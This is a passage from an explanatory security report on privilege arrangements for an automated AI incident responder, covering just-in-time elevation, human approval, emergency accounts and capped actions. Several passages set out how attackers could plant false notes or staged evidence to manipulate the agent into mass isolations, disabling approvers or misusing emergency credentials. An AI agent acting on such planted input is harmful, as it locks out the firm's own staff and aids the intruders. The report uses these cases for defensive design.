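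Stealing data usually takes longer. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, drew on more than 750 major cases.

Some of this year's attacks were much faster. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), Microsoft linked an intrusion at an internet provider to an AI attack tool. The attacker planted web shells, small programs that give remote control, on three servers within 13 minutes. In a case that CrowdStrike reported, attackers went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). But in a Unit 42 case covered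 in Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (2026), breaching a whole network took just under ten hours.

All these companies sell security products or services, and the shortest times they report are extreme cases. Many intruders also go unnoticed for much longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in 2025 across investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A five-minute wait for approval makes little difference after two weeks, but it matters when the firm detects an attack early, which is when an automated responder is most useful.

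Mandiant also found that when criminals break in and pass their access to another group, the median time to handoff is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such handoffs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. Still, Kutscher advises firms to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a more dangerous group may already be inside. A firm that follows this advice will elevate its responder more often, and its approvers will get more requests if a person must approve every elevation.

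### What waiting costs

Suppose an intruder takes over a laptop at 3:00 a.m. and the responder decides to isolate it at 3:02, roughly as fast as Defender acted at QNET. The table compares four arrangements. The two-second figure comes from Microsoft's sample role assignment, and the approvers' response times are assumptions. The last column uses a CrowdStrike executive's estimate, given to Columbus, that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker.

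| Arrangement | Added delay | Isolation request goes out | Commands an AI attacker can issue during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | None | 3:02 | 0 |
| Automatic elevation | 2 seconds | 3:02 | About 1 |
| Approver awake | 5 minutes | 3:07 | 125 |
| Approvers asleep until 7:00 | 3 hours 58 minutes | 7:00 | 5,950 |

Automatic elevation adds almost no delay here. The delay is longer if the agent has to wait for a cached token to expire, so the firm should time the whole sequence, from the alert to the first successful isolation.

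None of the four arrangements is fast enough to stop an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds, because even an agent with standing access must first decide to act. Defender spent most of its response time at QNET on that decision, so faster analysis would save far more time than removing a two-second elevation step.

If an approver answers in five minutes, the responder still has 22 minutes before the average breakout. If the approvers are asleep, the average intruder will have moved beyond the laptop three and a half hours before anyone isolates it, and the fastest quarter of intruders will have reached data theft by 4:12. PIM keeps the request open for 24 hours, so a firm that needs an answer at night has to pay someone to be on call.

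Even on-call staff may need time to organise a response. In September 2026, attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit run by volunteers, and used AI agents for the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that DIVD detected attacks in 19 minutes on average, but took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the intrusion. Its volunteers had to assemble in person and spent part of that time planning. A large firm with a night shift should respond much faster, but DIVD's figures show that detection can be a small part of the delay. Outside help may also be slow to arrive. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend in November when companies under attack needed help and the incident-response firms that one specialist called were at capacity.

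### When the identity platform fails

PIM runs on Entra, so if Entra is down, an agent can't activate a role. It can't get a new token either, which limits how much standing access would help. An agent with a permanent role and a fresh 60-minute token may be able to work for another hour, while an agent whose role is inactive can't start. Standing access helps more in a partial failure, when sign-in still works but PIM or the firm's own ticket check doesn't.

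Human approval adds more points of failure. The approver has to receive the request, sign in and often pass a multifactor check. Microsoft warns that a mobile network outage can stop administrators from completing that check if they rely on phone calls or text messages. Sign-in can also fail if an organization's Entra accounts depend on a separate sign-in system that has an outage.

A firm can lock itself out through its own PIM settings. Suppose it makes every Global Administrator and every Privileged Role Administrator, the role that manages other roles, eligible rather than active. It requires approval to activate either role but doesn't name any approvers. PIM then falls back on whoever has one of these roles active, and nobody does. An administrator can request activation, but no one can approve it, so nobody can manage the directory. The same happens if the firm names approvers and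 someone later removes all of them from the directory. A manipulated agent that disabled every approver's account would probably have much the same effect.

An intruder who controls the platform is harder to deal with than an outage. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups targeted identity services in 2025, along with backups and the systems that manage virtual machines. An intruder with the Global Administrator role could cancel the agent's eligibility, replace the approvers or disable the agent. Giving the agent a permanent role wouldn't prevent this, since the intruder could remove that role just as easily.

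To contain machines in that situation, the firm needs a method that doesn't rely on Entra. For example, staff might cut off part of the network using a firewall or network switch that has its own administrator accounts. Those accounts have standing access, so the firm has to protect them separately and ensure that an intruder in Entra can't reset their passwords.

### Emergency accounts

Microsoft recommends keeping at least two emergency access accounts, often called "break glass" accounts, in case administrators are locked out. Each has the Global Administrator role permanently active, as a deliberate exception to just-in-time elevation. The accounts should exist only in the cloud, so that they still work if the firm's other sign-in systems fail.

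Because these accounts have so much power, Microsoft asks firms to protect them in ways that would be impractical for everyday accounts:

- Each account signs in with a physical security key, another form of passkey or a certificate, and uses a different method from the firm's other administrators.
- The firm keeps the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations.
- Staff use the accounts only from a designated secure computer.
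- Every sign-in triggers an alert to other administrators, and the firm reviews what the person did.
- Staff test the accounts at least every 90 days.

The firm should also exclude these accounts from Conditional Access policies that block or restrict sign-in, because a faulty policy could lock them out too. The physical protection then matters more, since anyone who stole the security key would face fewer checks.

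Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends long random passwords and exempting at least one account from multifactor requirements, but according to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, emergency accounts are no longer exempt from Microsoft's mandatory multifactor check. A firm that followed the older advice may discover during an emergency that the password in its safe isn't enough to sign in.

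An agent with access to an emergency account could recover from a PIM failure in seconds, while a person might need an hour to reach the safe at night. But the agent's software would need access to the credential, which defeats the purpose of the safe. An attacker who deceived the agent could then use the firm's most powerful role, with few restrictions on sign-in. Routine use would also make the alerts less useful, because staff would get used to them.

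An agent therefore shouldn't be able to use or change emergency accounts. It can still watch for sign-ins to them and call the people authorised to open the safe. If the firm wants its responder to keep working when PIM fails, it can give the responder one narrow permission that doesn't depend on PIM.

### The argument over reversible actions

Isolating a laptop is a good candidate for such a permission. The action is urgent because an intruder may move to another machine within half an hour. It affects one employee, and a security analyst can usually reverse it with one command.

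A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a responder should act without waiting for approval. Suppose that the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop loses four hours of work, and that a five-minute wait for approval gives a real intruder a 5% chance of reaching another machine, which would take 200 hours to clean up. When the alert is genuine, waiting adds an average of ten hours of clean-up. When the alert is false, waiting saves four hours of work, provided that the approver catches the mistake. The firm therefore loses fewer hours on average by acting immediately if more than about 29% of its alerts are genuine.

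Replacing this permission with automatic elevation would mainly protect against credential theft between alerts, not against deception, but the agent would be unable to isolate anything when PIM fails.

This argument is flawed because it counts each mistake separately. An attacker can raise the share of false alerts by triggering them deliberately, and can persuade the agent to make the same mistake many times. If the agent isolated 1,500 healthy laptops, the result would be an outage, even though each isolation is reversible. At four hours of lost work per laptop, the total would be 6,000 hours, and probably more, because some of those laptops belong to the people who would have to release the others.

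Some attackers may want a responder to lock out the firm's own staff. Kutscher describes criminal groups that try to stop their victims from recovering, so that the victims have to pay or rebuild. A lockout would do part of that work for them without any malware. Enriquez's test showed that staged evidence can cause such a lockout, but it did not measure how often criminals try this.

Standing access is also a familiar weakness in ordinary attacks. Microsoft's own testers most often exploit "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", according to the company's *Digital Defense Report 2026*, quoted by Coker (2026) in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. In the same report, Microsoft warns that AI has cut the time attackers need to find credentials, move between machines and steal data from days to minutes. Firms therefore have reason both to remove privileges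 and to respond faster.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin about AI attack tools, urges organisations to give every account the minimum permissions it needs. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), published two days later, reports on the agency's push for quicker responses. These aims are compatible if a firm restricts the actions an agent can take more tightly than the times it can take them. An agent with standing permission to isolate up to five workstations an hour has less power than one that can activate a role for an hour and isolate any machine in the firm.

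The better compromise is to keep the capped action available to the agent without giving it the role behind that action. An elevation broker can hold the permission, accept isolation requests at any time and count them. The first five in an hour go through immediately, and a person has to approve the sixth. The broker then has standing access, and it needs a way to reach the security product that doesn't pass through PIM, or it will fail when PIM does.

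### Three response actions compared

Isolating a workstation, disabling an administrator's account and revoking every session can all be right in a serious attack, but some of these actions do much more harm than others when taken by mistake.

| Action | Urgency | Reversibility | Reach | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one workstation | High | Usually easy | One employee | Standing access through a broker, with a cap |
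| Disable one administrator | High | Slower, and another administrator has to do it | One account, but perhaps one the firm needs that night | Automatic elevation to sign the account out, then human approval to disable it |
| Revoke every session | Usually low | None, since everyone must sign in again | The whole firm | Human approval |

With a cap of five workstation isolations an hour, a manipulated agent can disrupt five employees before a person has to look at the requests. The firm should exclude servers from this arrangement, because isolating one can stop a business that depends on it. It should also exclude the computers that its administrators and approvers use. Where the security product can't support a broker, automatic elevation is the next best choice, since a two-second delay rarely matters.

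An attacker with a stolen administrator account can quickly create another, so the firm can't wait until morning to disable the stolen one. But if the account hasn't been stolen, disabling it may lock out the person who knows how to stop the attack. Another administrator can quickly re-enable the account, though it may not regain email access for more than half an hour.

The firm can split the response into two steps. In the first, the broker revokes that administrator's sessions under fixed rules, without human approval. A mistaken revocation is much easier to repair than a mistakenly disabled account, because a legitimate administrator can sign in again within a minute or so. A thief who has stolen only a session can't sign in again, although their current access token may keep working for a while. In the second step, an on-call person decides whether to disable the account. That person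 must not be the administrator whose account is under suspicion, because if the account is stolen, the approval request would go to the thief.

The harder case is when no one answers. If the agent may disable the account after ten minutes of silence, an attacker can plant a false note at 3:00 a.m. and wait for the agent to act on it. But requiring approval every time would let someone who has really stolen the account use it until morning. The firm could allow automatic disabling only when its records contain an event that planted text can't produce, such as the account granting the Global Administrator role to an unfamiliar user. It should also limit automatic disabling to one administrator a night, so that an attacker can't lock out the whole team by staging evidence.

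**Revoking every session** signs everyone out and makes them log in again. It makes sense if an intruder has stolen sessions from many accounts and the firm can't tell which. If the firm knows which ten accounts are affected, revoking only their sessions stops the intruder just as quickly without interrupting the other 1,990 employees.

Nobody can restore the old sessions after a mass revocation, so employees have to sign in again. If each of 2,000 employees needs two minutes, the firm loses about 67 hours of work even when everything goes well. Some employees will have forgotten a password or left their phone at home, and they will call the help desk. Help Net Security describes a criminal group called UNC3944 that impersonates employees and asks help desks to reset passwords or change multifactor settings. Its calls would be much harder to spot among hundreds of genuine ones.

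The revocation also signs out the staff handling the incident. Before approving it, a person should confirm that new sign-ins work, that those staff have their security keys with them, and that someone can reach an emergency account. If the multifactor service is down, revoking every session would turn a partial failure into a firm-wide lockout.
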